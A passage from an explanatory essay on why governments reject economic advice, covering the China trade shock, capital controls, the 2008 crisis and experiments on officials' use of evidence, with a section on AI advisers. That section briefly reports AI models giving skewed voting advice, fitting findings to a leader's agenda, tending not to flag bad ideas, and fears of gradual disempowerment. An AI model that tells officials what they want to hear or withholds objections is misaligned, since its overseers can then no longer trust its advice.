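A leader can also lose office by taking the advice. In December 1971 Ghana's prime minister, Kofi Busia, signed an agreement with the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and devalued the currency by 44%. The overvalued currency and controls on farm prices had been moving income from farmers to city dwellers, whose support Ghana's governments needed. Riots followed, and two weeks after he announced the devaluation, the army overthrew Busia's elected government and reversed it.

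Acemoglu and Robinson call their examples mainly illustrative, and they chose cases that ended badly. They warn that reforms are dangerous when they enrich powerful groups, which then become stronger, and also when they take money from powerful groups, which then fight back, as they did in Ghana. An adviser who always obeyed both warnings would rarely recommend anything. The more useful lesson is that a forecast of a reform's effects should include the political ones.

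### Imports from China

China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, a year after the United States granted it permanent normal trade relations. Economists knew that some Americans would lose from Chinese imports, but they expected the losses to be small and widely spread. They thought that if a furniture factory in North Carolina closed, its workers would move to other industries or regions. Pay would then fall slightly for less-educated workers across the country, and the factory's town would suffer little more than Houston or Miami.

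In the 1990s, economists argued about whether trade with poor countries was holding down wages. By 2000 most had concluded that new technology mattered more, according to VoxEU's *The 1990s trade and wages debate in retrospect*. Paul Krugman later admitted that economists had looked at broad classes of workers and neglected particular industries and communities. He called this "a major mistake – one in which I shared" (quoted in Noahpinion's *DeLong vs Krugman on globalization*, 2018).

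The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson revealed the mistake by comparing commuting zones, the areas within which people live and work, according to the share of their workers in industries where Chinese imports grew quickly. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021) found that the imports lowered the share of working-age Americans with manufacturing jobs by 1.54 percentage points between 2000 and 2019, more than half of the total fall. Few of the affected areas replaced the lost jobs with other work, and 86% of the loss appeared as a fall in overall employment. The damage persisted even though Chinese competition stopped intensifying around 2010.

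*Import Competition and the Great U.S. Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2015) estimated that growth in Chinese imports after 1999 directly eliminated about 560,000 manufacturing jobs by 2011, a tenth of the decline in manufacturing employment. Closed factories also stop buying from their suppliers, and including links between industries raised the estimate to about 2 million jobs across the whole economy. A separate estimate based on local labour markets was 2.4 million.

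The country as a whole probably still gained. Two models that Autor and colleagues cite put the average gain at about 0.2% of income. But an area whose income fell by 1% relative to the national average would still be about 0.8% worse off after receiving that gain. The number of areas that lost therefore depends on the size of the average gain:

| Assumed average gain | Share of Americans living in areas that lost overall |
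|---|---|
| 0.22% | 32.8% |
| 0.44% | 15.9% |
| 1.25% | 6.3% |

The last row uses a high estimate of how much Chinese imports lowered prices. All three rows rely on estimates of local income losses that are only marginally statistically significant, so the shares are rough. But consumers would have to have benefited enormously for every area to have gained.

Economists had expected new jobs to replace the ones lost in the exposed areas, and they did, but about ten years later and largely for other people. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, followed individual workers and found that employment in these areas more than recovered after 2010, mostly in services such as shops, restaurants and schools. But the new jobs paid less, and many went to young people and immigrants entering work for the first time. Former factory workers were more likely to stop working, and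 less likely to move away, than similar workers elsewhere.

Economists could have known some of this in the 1990s. They had already found that workers who lose their jobs in mass layoffs tend to earn less for the rest of their careers, and that less-educated workers rarely leave a depressed area. Trade with China also had political effects of the kind that Acemoglu and Robinson describe. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025) report in *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* that areas with more exposure to Chinese imports became more likely to elect politicians from the right wing of the Republican Party. The growth in imports may therefore have helped elect people who wanted less trade.

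### Free movement of capital

Many economists made a similar case for letting money cross borders freely, arguing that savers in rich countries would earn more by lending to poor ones, and poor countries could build factories sooner. In September 1997 the committee of ministers that guides the IMF declared that open capital movements increase prosperity when combined with sound policies and strong banks. It supported amending the IMF's founding treaty to promote them.

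A financial crisis was already spreading through East Asia, where foreign lenders were pulling out money they had recently lent. Suppose a firm borrows $1 million when a dollar costs 25 units of local currency, and so owes 25 million. If lenders leave and the price of a dollar doubles, the firm owes 50 million, but its customers at home pay no more than before. When many firms fail because of such debts, their banks fail too.

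Too few member governments supported the amendment, and the Fund never adopted it. Many countries opened up to capital flows anyway. These flows averaged less than 5% of world output in 1980–1999 and reached about 20% by 2007, according to the IMF (2012).

Trade reforms helped growth on average, but the evidence that opening to foreign capital does so is much weaker. *The IMF's Approach to Capital Account Liberalization* (Tan 2015), a review by the IMF's own evaluation office, describes an analysis of more than 2,000 statistical estimates that found no robust link between financial openness and growth. IMF economists also found that output fell less during the global financial crisis in countries with capital controls, which limit or tax the flow of capital across borders.

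In November 2012 the IMF's executive board agreed that there should be "no presumption" that fully liberalizing capital flows is right for every country at all times. It accepted that capital controls can be useful in some circumstances, such as during a sudden surge of foreign money. Ten years later the Fund also accepted that countries with dangerous foreign-currency debts may restrict inflows before a surge begins, according to the IMF's *The Institutional View on Liberalization and Management of Capital Flows*.

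The 1997 position was an official consensus that economists in general may never have shared. Tan notes that economists had little agreement on the net benefits of free capital movement when the Fund first evaluated its record in 2005. That evaluation found no evidence that the Fund had pressed countries indiscriminately to open up. Even the 2012 compromise was fragile, because some board members still wanted full liberalization as the long-run goal. Still, later evidence supports the governments that refused to write the 1997 view into the treaty.

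### The financial crisis of 2008

Economists' worst failure in finance was to overlook the danger of heavy short-term borrowing by banks. By 2007 several large American investment banks held about $30 of assets for every $1 of their own money and had borrowed the rest, much of it for very short periods. At that ratio, a fall of just over 3% in the value of the assets wipes out the bank's own money. Lenders who fear this stop lending, and the bank has to sell assets, which pushes their value down further. Most central banks' forecasting models had little or no role for banks. In May 2007 Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve chair and a leading scholar of the Great Depression, said he did not expect trouble in risky mortgages to spread significantly to the rest of the economy.

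Economists had also recommended some of the deregulation that came before the crisis, and with good evidence. After the Depression, American law had kept banks from expanding across state lines and separated ordinary banking from investment banking. Acemoglu and Robinson cite research that growth accelerated when states removed some restrictions on banks. But they argue that deregulation also made finance more powerful. Financial firms' profits grew by 800% between 1980 and 2005 after adjusting for inflation, compared with 250% for other firms. The industry's political donations rose from $61 million in 1990 to $260 million in 2006. In their account, its influence helped keep new products, including complex mortgage-based securities, largely unregulated.

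A few people did give warnings. In 1998 Brooksley Born, a lawyer who ran the agency that regulates futures markets, asked whether the government should regulate privately traded derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Fed chair Alan Greenspan and the Treasury opposed her, and in 2000 Congress exempted most of these contracts from regulation. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, told a meeting of central bankers that the way the finance industry paid people encouraged them to take hidden risks. Larry Summers, who had been Treasury secretary in 2000, called the argument misguided. Members of Congress would have done better to side with Born than with the most prominent economists in government.

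### Who pays economists

Ferguson also charges that money corrupted the advice. His example is a 2004 article in which Glenn Hubbard, the dean of Columbia Business School, and William Dudley, then chief economist of Goldman Sachs, argued that derivatives had made the financial system safer. Ferguson says that Goldman persuaded Hubbard to write it. He also says that many prominent economists got most of their income from corporate payments in those years, but he gives no figures. The article is weak evidence that money changed anyone's conclusions, because Dudley's job made the bank's interest obvious and many economists with no ties to banks held the same view. Ferguson has a financial interest too, since he invests in AI companies and complains in his column that economists underestimate AI.

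There is better evidence that economists failed to disclose their ties. Jessica Carrick-Hagenbarth and Gerald Epstein (2012) examined 19 prominent academic economists who had helped write proposals for financial reform. Most had worked with private financial firms but rarely mentioned it in their articles or interviews. The American Economic Association adopted stricter disclosure rules for its journals in 2012.

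To show bias, researchers have to compare the conclusions of people with different employers. *Fifty Shades of QE* (Fabo et al., 2021) does this for 54 studies of large bond purchases by central banks. Central banks' own economists found bigger benefits for output than academics did, and those who reported bigger benefits later had better careers. The central banks' economists may also have known more about the policy, but a finance minister would still be sensible to give less weight to an institution's research on its own success.

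### How economists can reply

For two centuries, since David Ricardo, economists have said that trade creates losers, and many have recommended compensating them. The United States has a programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports, but Autor and colleagues describe it as far too small to have reached most of them. Economists can blame Congress for that, but as Alan Blinder says, governments rarely compensate the losers from trade. An economist who knows this and still recommends lower tariffs is in practice recommending them without compensation, and should say whether lower tariffs would be worthwhile even then.

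Economists' advice is easier to defend when it is compared with the alternatives. Studies cited by Autor and colleagues found that American tariffs on China during Trump's first term raised prices without increasing employment in the protected industries. Hanson (2026), in *Righting Globalization's Wrongs*, reports that recent tariffs have done little for jobs or earnings in the regions that Chinese imports hurt. Hanson would instead subsidize training and investment in distressed areas, with careful auditing. This approach is promising, but Autor and colleagues note that few researchers have tested whether such programmes reduce the harm from import competition.

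It is consistent to think that imports hurt a town in 2003 and that a tariff would not help it now, because the factory has closed, its suppliers have gone, and many of its workers have retired. *“China Shock” Economists Try to Make the Profession See Reality*, from the Coalition for Prosperous America, which campaigns for tariffs, wrongly accuses Autor and Hanson of contradicting themselves by documenting the harm from imports and still supporting free trade.

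### Forecasts and value judgments

Two people can accept every number in the research on China and still disagree about whether the United States should have opened its market. The size of the average gain and the number of people who lost are questions of fact, but deciding whether the policy was worthwhile also requires judging how much each person's gain or loss matters.

Suppose a trade deal would give 90 people $200 each and cost another 10 people $1,500 each. The gains total $18,000 and the losses $15,000, so an economist who counts every dollar equally recommends the deal. A minister might think that a dollar lost by someone who loses a job matters one and a half times as much as a dollar saved on cheaper goods. She therefore counts the losses as $22,500 and rejects the deal. She would accept it if she gave losses a weight below 1.2. She has made no mistake about economics. She and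 the economist have each chosen a weight, even if he never mentions his, and a better forecast of the deal's effects could not settle which weight to use.

The same problem arises with foreigners. Krugman (2016), in *Leave Zombies Be*, gives great weight to the higher incomes that hundreds of millions of people in poor countries now earn. The case for trade with China is much stronger if a Chinese farmer who finds factory work counts as much as an American who loses it. A senator from Ohio may think her job is to put Ohioans first. Economists can estimate both workers' incomes, but their training doesn't equip them to decide how to weigh one against the other.

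Politicians can't use this distinction to excuse every refusal. A president who says that tariffs will bring back factory jobs is making a forecast, and evidence can show it is wrong. If he would still want the tariffs knowing that the jobs would not return, he is making a value judgment. Reed Smoot, by contrast, was disputing a fact when he insisted that a higher sugar duty posed no threat to consumers.

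Economists also make a value judgment when they decide which effects to estimate. In the 1990s they mostly compared workers with more and less education, so they had few estimates of what would happen to a particular furniture town. A politician who saw only the average gain would not have known there was a loss to weigh against it.

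## What AI advisers would change: three views

In the 1990s, an economist would have needed months to estimate how Chinese imports would affect one furniture town. AI has since made such studies much faster. On November 18, 2026, Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) under President Obama, typed one sentence about Britain's minimum wage into an AI system he had built. He then taught a class and had lunch, and within three hours he had a 90-page paper, according to the podcast *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman* (2026).

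Some people expect AI to change little about which advice governments follow, because governments rarely lacked analysis. Others think AI could weaken several barriers that have kept governments from following good advice. Still others worry that governments will follow AI advice too readily.

### What AI already does for economic advisers

Furman's system, Paperwright, uses Anthropic's AI model Claude to pick a question, read the literature, gather data, write an analysis plan before it has any results, and have simulated referees review the draft. Furman has posted five of the resulting papers in *AI-Generated Economics Papers*. One identifies when each of 182 American counties got its first data center and finds no detectable change in household electricity prices over the next six years.

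Nobody has verified or edited these papers, and Furman presents them as experiments. He also contributed more than a single sentence to some of them. His prompt for the electricity paper named the data sources, statistical methods and kind of economic model to use, and choosing those well takes training.

AI can check economists' work too. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, gave an AI workflow the data and code behind 4,452 published articles. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices, about three-quarters of the total. A discrepancy can be trivial, so this doesn't show how many of the articles reached wrong conclusions.

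In October 2026 Furman told the journalist Neil Irwin that if he had to choose between 20 CEA staff members and current AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose the AI (Irwin 2026, *AI economic research is getting really good*). Many former colleagues objected, but he decided he might have understated his case. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the CEA did with about 35 when he ran it. He thinks AI could have done 95% of his first job there, as a junior economist under President Clinton. The other 5% was helping the economist Joseph Stiglitz on trips.

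This is one experienced person's judgment, and nobody has tried to run the CEA with ten people. There is less evidence on what governments do with AI. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) cites a report that 37% of British government departments were using AI that year and the same share were testing it or planning to use it. One British tool, Redbox, helped with ministers' paperwork. In the United States, Casey Mulligan, chief economist at the Department of Health and Human Services, built AI tools at two federal offices. He says that faster research made officials ask for more of it, so the offices needed more economists. But officials can ask for more research without following it.

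### Why little might change

By Furman's account, AI is best at the part of the work furthest from the decision. The tasks he would leave to people are mostly the ones that turn advice into policy, such as going to meetings, briefing the president, testifying to Congress and persuading other officials. He also worked at the National Economic Council, which manages the policy process inside the White House. Because most of its junior staff spend their time running meetings and building coalitions, he thinks they are safer from AI than even senior economists at the CEA.

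Suppose a government's economists give sound advice on 80 of every 100 questions. The minister accepts half of that advice, and the legislature passes a fifth of what she accepts, so 8 of the 100 questions end in sound policy. Perfect analysis would raise that to 10. If the legislature instead passed two-fifths of what she accepts, the number would rise to 16 with no improvement in the analysis.

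In several of the earlier cases, there was plenty of analysis. Congress had the economists' petition in 1930, and many members who were ready to vote for the balanced-budget amendment in the 1990s knew the arguments against it.

In Neil Irwin's *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (2026), Jared Bernstein, who chaired the CEA under President Biden, gives an answer similar to Furman's. He says that busy White House officials want an accurate reading of a jobs report, but also want to know how it fits "our narrative, our agenda, the president's trip today to Iowa". He thinks that reading the room matters most, and that AI is bad at it and probably always will be.

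His forecast about AI is the weaker part of this argument. He says he is no expert on AI, and an AI system with the president's speeches and schedule could probably draft the memo for Iowa. But he is a reliable source on what a White House wants. If officials want findings that fit an agenda they already have, they will want the same from an AI, even if it is a better analyst.

AI could even make it easier to misuse research. Furman's interviewer, Scott Wallsten of the Technology Policy Institute, asked how policymakers will decide what to believe if every side can produce competent-looking studies overnight. A politician who had already decided on a tax cut used to need an economist who favoured it, but can now have AI write a paper supporting it. Automated checks can catch calculation errors, but two studies with correct calculations can still disagree because they make different assumptions.

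The main weakness of this view is that analysis was sometimes missing. Economists had few estimates of what trade would do to particular towns, and India could act quickly in 1991 partly because a few officials already had an alternative to import controls. Most finance ministries can't afford to prepare detailed plans for crises that may never come. With AI, a small ministry could keep dozens of these plans up to date.

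### Informing voters

Andrew Hall, a political economist, hopes AI will improve politics much more broadly, not just the advice governments receive. *Building Political Superintelligence* uses "political superintelligence" to mean tools that help citizens and governments see facts and trade-offs more clearly, contest power and act more effectively. Hall cites Snyder and Strömberg's research on American newspapers, which found that where the press covered politicians more closely, voters knew more about them and were less partisan, and the politicians worked harder. He thinks AI could multiply these effects.

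Hall also proposes giving every citizen an AI delegate that would follow politics for her. It could read council minutes, track what her representatives do between elections, file comments on proposed rules and suggest how to vote.

Such delegates could weaken the advantage of concentrated interests. In the earlier example, a tariff cost each consumer $1.50 a year, too little to justify reading the bill. A delegate could read it for a fraction of a cent. Sending an objection might achieve little, because the producers would have delegates too and a senator could ignore ten million automated letters. But 200 such tariffs would cost each consumer $300 a year. Before an election, a consumer's delegate could tally her senator's votes on all of them, which no consumer would do by hand.

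Hall's own tests show that current systems are not ready for this. AI models advised left-wing voters in Japan to support the Communist Party, apparently because they could read plenty of material on the party's website but little from established newspapers. In another test, small changes in the wording of shareholder proposals reversed AI recommendations on how to vote. Agents that did repetitive, grinding work became more likely to express grievances in Marxist terms. Researchers can measure these faults and probably reduce them. A harder problem is that a company owns the model behind each delegate and can change how it behaves.

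Better information also can't settle every dispute, as Hall accepts. A steelworker and a car buyer may understand a steel tariff perfectly and still want different things.

### Advisers that everyone trusts

In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Ben Goldhaber considers what could happen if many people trusted AI advisers at once. He worries about a race to build AI that rapidly improves itself. He imagines that the public and every government have advisers that reason well, and that they can rely on one another's advisers too. If the race is dangerous, each government would hear this from its own adviser and know that its rivals had heard the same.

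The scramble for gold in the 1920s shows when this could help. Suppose two central banks each decide whether to hoard gold or release it. If both release it, each gets a payoff of 9. A bank that hoards gets 5 whatever the other does, and a bank that releases gold alone gets 0. Releasing is worthwhile if the other bank is more than 5/9 (about 56%) likely to release too. Each bank may hoard only because it doubts that the other will release, and shared advice could remove that doubt.

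But suppose a bank gets 11 if it hoards while the other releases gold. Each bank then does better by hoarding, whatever it expects the other to do. Both can understand this perfectly and still end up with 5. They need an agreement they can enforce, and a trusted adviser could at most help them design one.

*Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* lists many ways Goldhaber's hope could fail. For example, governments may be unable to tell whether advice is wise, and AI companies may train their models not to raise concerns about AI. Different groups may also end up listening to different models, so that cautious groups hold back while others race ahead. Goldhaber also insists that nobody should build an adviser to promote a particular policy, because people would then have no reason to trust it.

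In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to help governments foresee the effects of their policies and avoid disastrous mistakes. They suggest that a system could earn trust by making forecasts that people can check, and that people might then trust it on questions whose answers nobody can check. But they warn that society may ignore important new ideas because of institutional inertia, vested interests or stubbornness. AI could make the stubbornness worse, because people who know that a machine can argue well for anything have some reason to resist even its sound arguments.

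### Designing compensation and bargains

Some voters reject a reform because they can't tell whether they will gain from it, and AI could give each of them a personal forecast. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 voters blocked lower tariffs because none of them knew whether they would be among the 20 winners or the 40 losers.

Suppose an AI tells each of the 60 whether she will gain, and is right 80% of the time. It correctly tells 16 of the 20 gainers that they will gain, and mistakenly tells 8 of the 40 losers the same. These 24 people each have a two-thirds chance of gaining, so they vote yes if they believe the forecast. With the 40 exporters' votes, the reform passes by 64 to 36. In this example, any accuracy above two-thirds is enough for the reform to pass.

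Personal forecasts can also defeat a reform. In the other example, all 100 voters accepted a change that would leave 70 of them slightly worse off, because nobody knew who the 70 would be. An accurate forecast would turn all 70 against it, even though the total gains were larger than the total losses. Personal forecasts would therefore make reforms that benefit most people easier to pass and reforms that benefit only a few harder to pass, unless the winners compensate the losers.

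AI could help design the compensation. By comparing thousands of schemes, it might find some that compensate people as the reform takes effect, as India's import permits did in 1991. But if a scheme depends on future governments continuing to pay, the people who lose from the reform will still doubt it.

The best-known experiment on AI and agreement tested the "Habermas Machine", a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They asked small groups of people in Britain to write their opinions on political questions. One AI model drafted statements that each group might endorse, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The members criticized the winning draft, and the system revised it.

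The experiments involved more than 5,000 people, who preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The system also worked in a virtual assembly of people chosen to resemble the British population. But the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals, and 56% is a modest majority. More importantly, nobody had to give anything up, and endorsing a statement about taxes is easier than accepting a higher tax bill.

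In early 2025 Bowling Green, Kentucky, tried something similar on a larger scale. Nearly 8,000 residents proposed ideas for the area's future and voted on one another's proposals online, and AI tools from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, summarized the results. More than 80% of voters agreed on over half of the roughly 4,000 ideas. Knowing where residents agree is useful to local politicians, who may hear mostly from angry people. But the participants were self-selected, and they listed what they wanted without deciding who would pay for it.

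MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a more ambitious use, in which AI systems bargain on behalf of rivals. Negotiators often hide what they would accept because revealing it weakens their position, so they can miss a deal that would suit everyone. Two AI delegates could exchange this information, report only the final agreement and delete the rest. In a tariff dispute, for example, the lowest payment each industry would accept could stay secret. Each side would have to be sure that the other's delegate had deleted the information, and would still need a way to enforce the deal.

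### When AI stops being an adviser

A government could also let an AI system make the decision itself, as it lets a central bank set interest rates. The system would then be more than an adviser, because its decisions would take effect without anyone having to approve each one.

In theory, this could help governments keep promises they are tempted to break. A government looking for the kind of central banker Kenneth Rogoff recommended can't see a candidate's true preferences. But it could try to build an AI system that puts the right weight on keeping inflation low, and publish how the system makes decisions. The system would have no personal financial stake in interest rates and would not be seeking reappointment.

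But delegation to AI would also be easier to undo. Lisa Cook challenged her removal from the Federal Reserve in court, but someone with access to an AI system could change its instructions without anyone outside noticing. The promise would be credible only if the law protected the system from both the government and the company that supplied it.

The people who control AI software can still take bribes, even though the software can't. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI "minister" called Diella, which was to take over decisions on public contracts to prevent corruption. Three months later a court put the head of the agency that had developed Diella under house arrest during an investigation into suspected rigging of tenders.

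### The danger of too much deference

Some of Furman's critics worry most about where future experts will come from. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist who worked for him at the CEA, pointed out that his staff went on to found the Yale Budget Lab and run economic policy at the Treasury. Furman himself learned to be an adviser in a job he thinks AI could now do. A government that stopped hiring junior economists might not notice a loss for twenty years, and then find nobody qualified to judge its AI's recommendations.

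Sahm also thinks AI would be bad at what she considers the CEA's most important job, stopping bad ideas. She makes this case in a Bloomberg column, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) summarized in *“用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战*. The economist Kenneth Arrow used to say that the most valuable thing he ever did was write a CEA memo in the 1960s against widening the Panama Canal with atomic bombs. Sahm says AI models tend not to point out bad ideas. In her experience, staff economists on loan from universities objected more often than political appointees did, because they had less to lose.

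She values human advisers who will tell the president that part of the agenda is a mistake, while Bernstein values those who can fit findings to that agenda. Developers could train AI to object more often, so her description of current models may not hold for later ones. Even then, a staff economist can resign or warn Congress, and a president who dislikes an AI system's objections can switch to another system.

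Relying on AI also becomes riskier if people can't check its reasoning. In August 2026 Markus Brunnermeier, a Princeton economist, warned central bankers about what he calls "asymmetric understanding". AI agents can learn how people think, but people may be unable to translate how an agent decides into concepts they know. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026) gives the example of a trading system that learned from decades of falling interest rates. It may have learned only to hold long-term bonds, and it would look skilled until rates rose. He is describing extreme scenarios, and he expects the benefits of AI in finance to outweigh the risks.

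AI advisers could also lead everyone to make the same mistake. Suppose five central banks each have an independent 10% chance of adopting a harmful theory. The chance that all five adopt it is one in 100,000. If all five follow one AI model that has the same 10% chance, it is one in ten. The banks would also find the mistake harder to notice. Economists learned that leaving the gold standard helped by comparing countries that left at different times. A model trained on what most economists wrote in the 1920s might have advised every country to stay.

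Jan Kulveit and co-authors take the worry furthest in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can strike, refuse to pay or disobey orders. If AI does the work and produces the wealth, a government can neglect its citizens, much as some oil-rich states already do. Citizens may still vote, but they would have less power to enforce their demands, and they might depend on AI even to understand what their government was doing.

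This can happen without any AI system seizing power. Each step can be voluntary and sensible, such as letting AI draft a budget because it makes fewer errors. A country that refuses may fall behind its rivals, so competition could push governments to take these steps even if the result is worse for everyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse give this possibility as one of their reasons for preparing early.

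This argument is a forecast, and the history of economic advice gives some reason to doubt it. Politicians have repeatedly rejected expert advice that would lose them votes, and they seem unlikely to start following it just because it comes from a machine. But the same government could defer too much to AI on some decisions and too little on others. As Alan Blinder's point about military bases suggests, it might let AI choose which hospitals to close while still setting the sugar tariff itself.

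### What each explanation predicts

| Why governments did not follow advice | What AI could change | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| They believed a different theory | It could test the theory and show officials the alternatives | AI may have learned the same theory |
| Organized interests won | It could make it cheap for consumers to follow votes | Lobbies can use AI too |
| They could not keep their promises | Advice changes little, but delegation to AI might help | Governments or suppliers could alter the system |
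| Voters could not tell who would gain | Personal forecasts and better compensation could win votes | Forecasts also alert the losers |
| The public did not believe economists | It could explain policies patiently to each person | People may distrust AI as well |
| The advice was incomplete or wrong | It could look for effects that economists missed | Shared errors could spread further |

AI advice is most likely to succeed where people lacked information, and least likely where they understood the advice and had reasons to reject it. Personal forecasts are the most promising use because they address uncertainty directly, but no government has tried them on a major reform.

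Much of the disagreement depends on whether officials act on better evidence when they get it. If they rarely do, Furman's ten people and their machines will produce excellent memos that have little effect. Hall and Goldhaber's hopes also require people to believe AI when it is right, while the worry about too much deference is that people will accept its mistakes. All of these predictions also depend on whom an AI adviser serves, since the citizen who asks for advice, the government that buys the system and the company that trains it may want different answers.

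## Do officials act on better evidence?

Several research teams have given officials evidence and recorded how the officials responded. If a lack of knowledge prevents better decisions, officials should act differently once they have the evidence, and some mayors in Brazil did.

### Brazilian mayors and tax reminders

Governments can collect more tax by reminding people to pay. In one trial in Peru, a reminder letter raised tax compliance by 10%, and a letter that also said most people pay on time raised it by 20%. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) tested whether mayors would adopt such letters if they knew about this research.

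Their main experiment covered 1,818 mayors who attended a convention in Brasília in late 2016. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen by lottery, to a 45-minute session where an instructor explained the findings, showed a sample letter and handed out a summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the town halls and asked whether they sent reminders.

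About 32% of the municipalities in the uninvited group did. Attending the session raised the share by about 10 percentage points, but only 38% of the invited mayors attended, so an invitation raised it by about 4 points on average. The data are consistent with an effect of attending anywhere from about zero to 21 points. Tax officials gave much the same answers as mayors, so the mayors probably weren't just trying to please the interviewers.

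The session gave mayors a ready-made letter as well as evidence. Hjort and colleagues accept that a plain recommendation might have worked equally well. The experiment therefore shows that telling mayors about a policy can lead them to adopt it, but not that they adopted it because of the research findings.

In a second experiment, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. They could then buy the results of a foreign trial with tickets for a lottery to win a trip to the United States. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Officials who saw a result moved their estimates about a third of the way towards it, and further if the study was large. About a quarter did not change their estimates at all.

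Many of these officials therefore wanted evidence they did not have. But Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they are cheap, easy to send and not obviously controversial.

### American cities and their own trials

A city that has tried a policy on its own residents has better evidence than a mayor who hears about a trial in Peru. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up all 73 randomized trials that 30 American cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, between 2015 and 2019. The trials tested nudges, which were small changes to the wording or presentation of letters and emails asking people to do things like pay a bill or apply to join the police. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what was asked from 15% to about 17%.

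Two to six years later, the cities were using the tested nudge in only 27% of cases:

| Type of trial | Share in which the city adopted the nudge |
|---|---|
| Nudge had no effect or a negative one | 25% |
| Positive effect, but possibly due to chance | 25% |
| Statistically significant positive effect | 30% |
| City staff who worked on the trial had left | 19% |
| At least one of them was still there | 33% |
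| City created the message for the trial | 12% |
| City was already sending the message | 67% |

The strength of the results made little difference to whether cities adopted a nudge. Cities failed to adopt two that had raised the response by more than 20 percentage points. Adoption depended mostly on whether the city had been sending the message before the trial. If it had, for example in a yearly letter about business taxes, staff only had to change the wording of something that would go out anyway. If the city had created the message for the trial, someone had to decide to send it again and find people to do the work, and usually nobody did.

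Postage can't be the main reason, because the gap was about as large for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send. Differences between well-run and badly run cities can't be the main reason either, because the gap also appears among trials in the same city. But trials weren't randomly assigned to use existing messages, so some other difference between them may explain part of the gap.

Evidence did seem to influence officials where a routine already existed. When cities tested nudges in existing messages, they adopted 90% of those that had a significant positive effect and 45% of the others, although this comparison is based on only 21 trials.

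DellaVigna and colleagues also asked what would help cities adopt successful nudges, surveying staff whose successful trials had not led to adoption and 45 officials elsewhere. Both groups said it would help most if decision-makers made adoption a priority, and ranked stronger evidence and reminders among the least helpful. One respondent described evaluation as "an 'extra' on top of employees doing their regular jobs". The average improvement was only 0.9 percentage points, but would have been 2.7 if cities had adopted every nudge that worked.

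The Brazilian results may partly follow the same pattern. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed them and estimated that the session persuaded about 42% of the municipalities that already sent a letter to adopt the recommended wording, but only about 3% of the others to start or change anything. The 42% figure is very uncertain, and a different model fits the data about as well.

### How officials read a study

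Even officials who use evidence can misjudge it. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 2 percentage points, and a new study finds 5. The standard rule for combining the two is

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study result − old estimate)

where *k* is the variance of the old estimate divided by the sum of both variances. Variance here measures uncertainty. If the official's estimate and the study are equally uncertain, *k* is 1/2 and the new estimate is 3.5 points. If the study's variance is four times as large, *k* is 1/5 and the new estimate is 2.6.

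Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, compared this rule with the behaviour of 400 people at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only 21% were policymakers, mainly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest worked for aid agencies or did research. Participants estimated how much cash payments or school meals would raise enrolment, saw hypothetical results from two studies, and then revised their estimates.

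They tended to give good news more weight than bad news and to take too little account of how precise a result was. After seeing six typical studies, someone with these habits would expect an effect of 4.5 points, rather than the 4.1 the rule implies, and would be too confident in that estimate. The evidence on precision is noisy, but rough calculations by Hjort and colleagues also suggest that Brazilian officials responded too little to sample size. The preference for good news is more doubtful, because it was not significant in every version of the analysis and the Brazilian officials did not show it.

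Evidence also affected how participants spent real money. In another part of the experiment, 308 of them divided funds between cash payments, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choices. On average, they gave 36% of the funds to cash payments. Seeing results for cash payments that were one percentage point higher raised that share by 7 percentage points.

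Training may make officials more responsive to evidence. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021), in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, worked with about 200 people entering an elite branch of government service in Pakistan. They call the participants "deputy ministers", but the World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?* says they are civil servants, not politicians. A lottery decided who studied a textbook on telling causes from correlations and who studied a self-help book. Both groups wrote graded essays and attended a workshop.

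Six months after getting the books, the officials chose between deworming schoolchildren and building school computer labs, a choice that similar officials faced at the time. They then read that a randomized trial had found 13% higher hourly earnings up to 20 years after deworming, and chose again. Among those with the statistics training, the share choosing deworming rose from 40% to 80%. The other group's choices did not shift in the same way.

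This effect is much larger than the one in Brazil, but the officials were only answering a question, and nobody had to pay for the programme or defend it. Responding strongly to a single trial is also wise only if its result is right, and researchers have argued for years about how much deworming helps. PIDE (2026), a policy brief from a Pakistani economics institute, describes a field experiment that trained judges in economics in the hope that they would better understand the social and commercial effects of their judgments.

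### Politicians and unwelcome numbers

Few of the officials in these experiments had a political reason to dislike what they read. But in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) gave 954 Danish city councillors numbers that some of them would not want to believe, because Danish parties have long disagreed about whether private providers should run public services.

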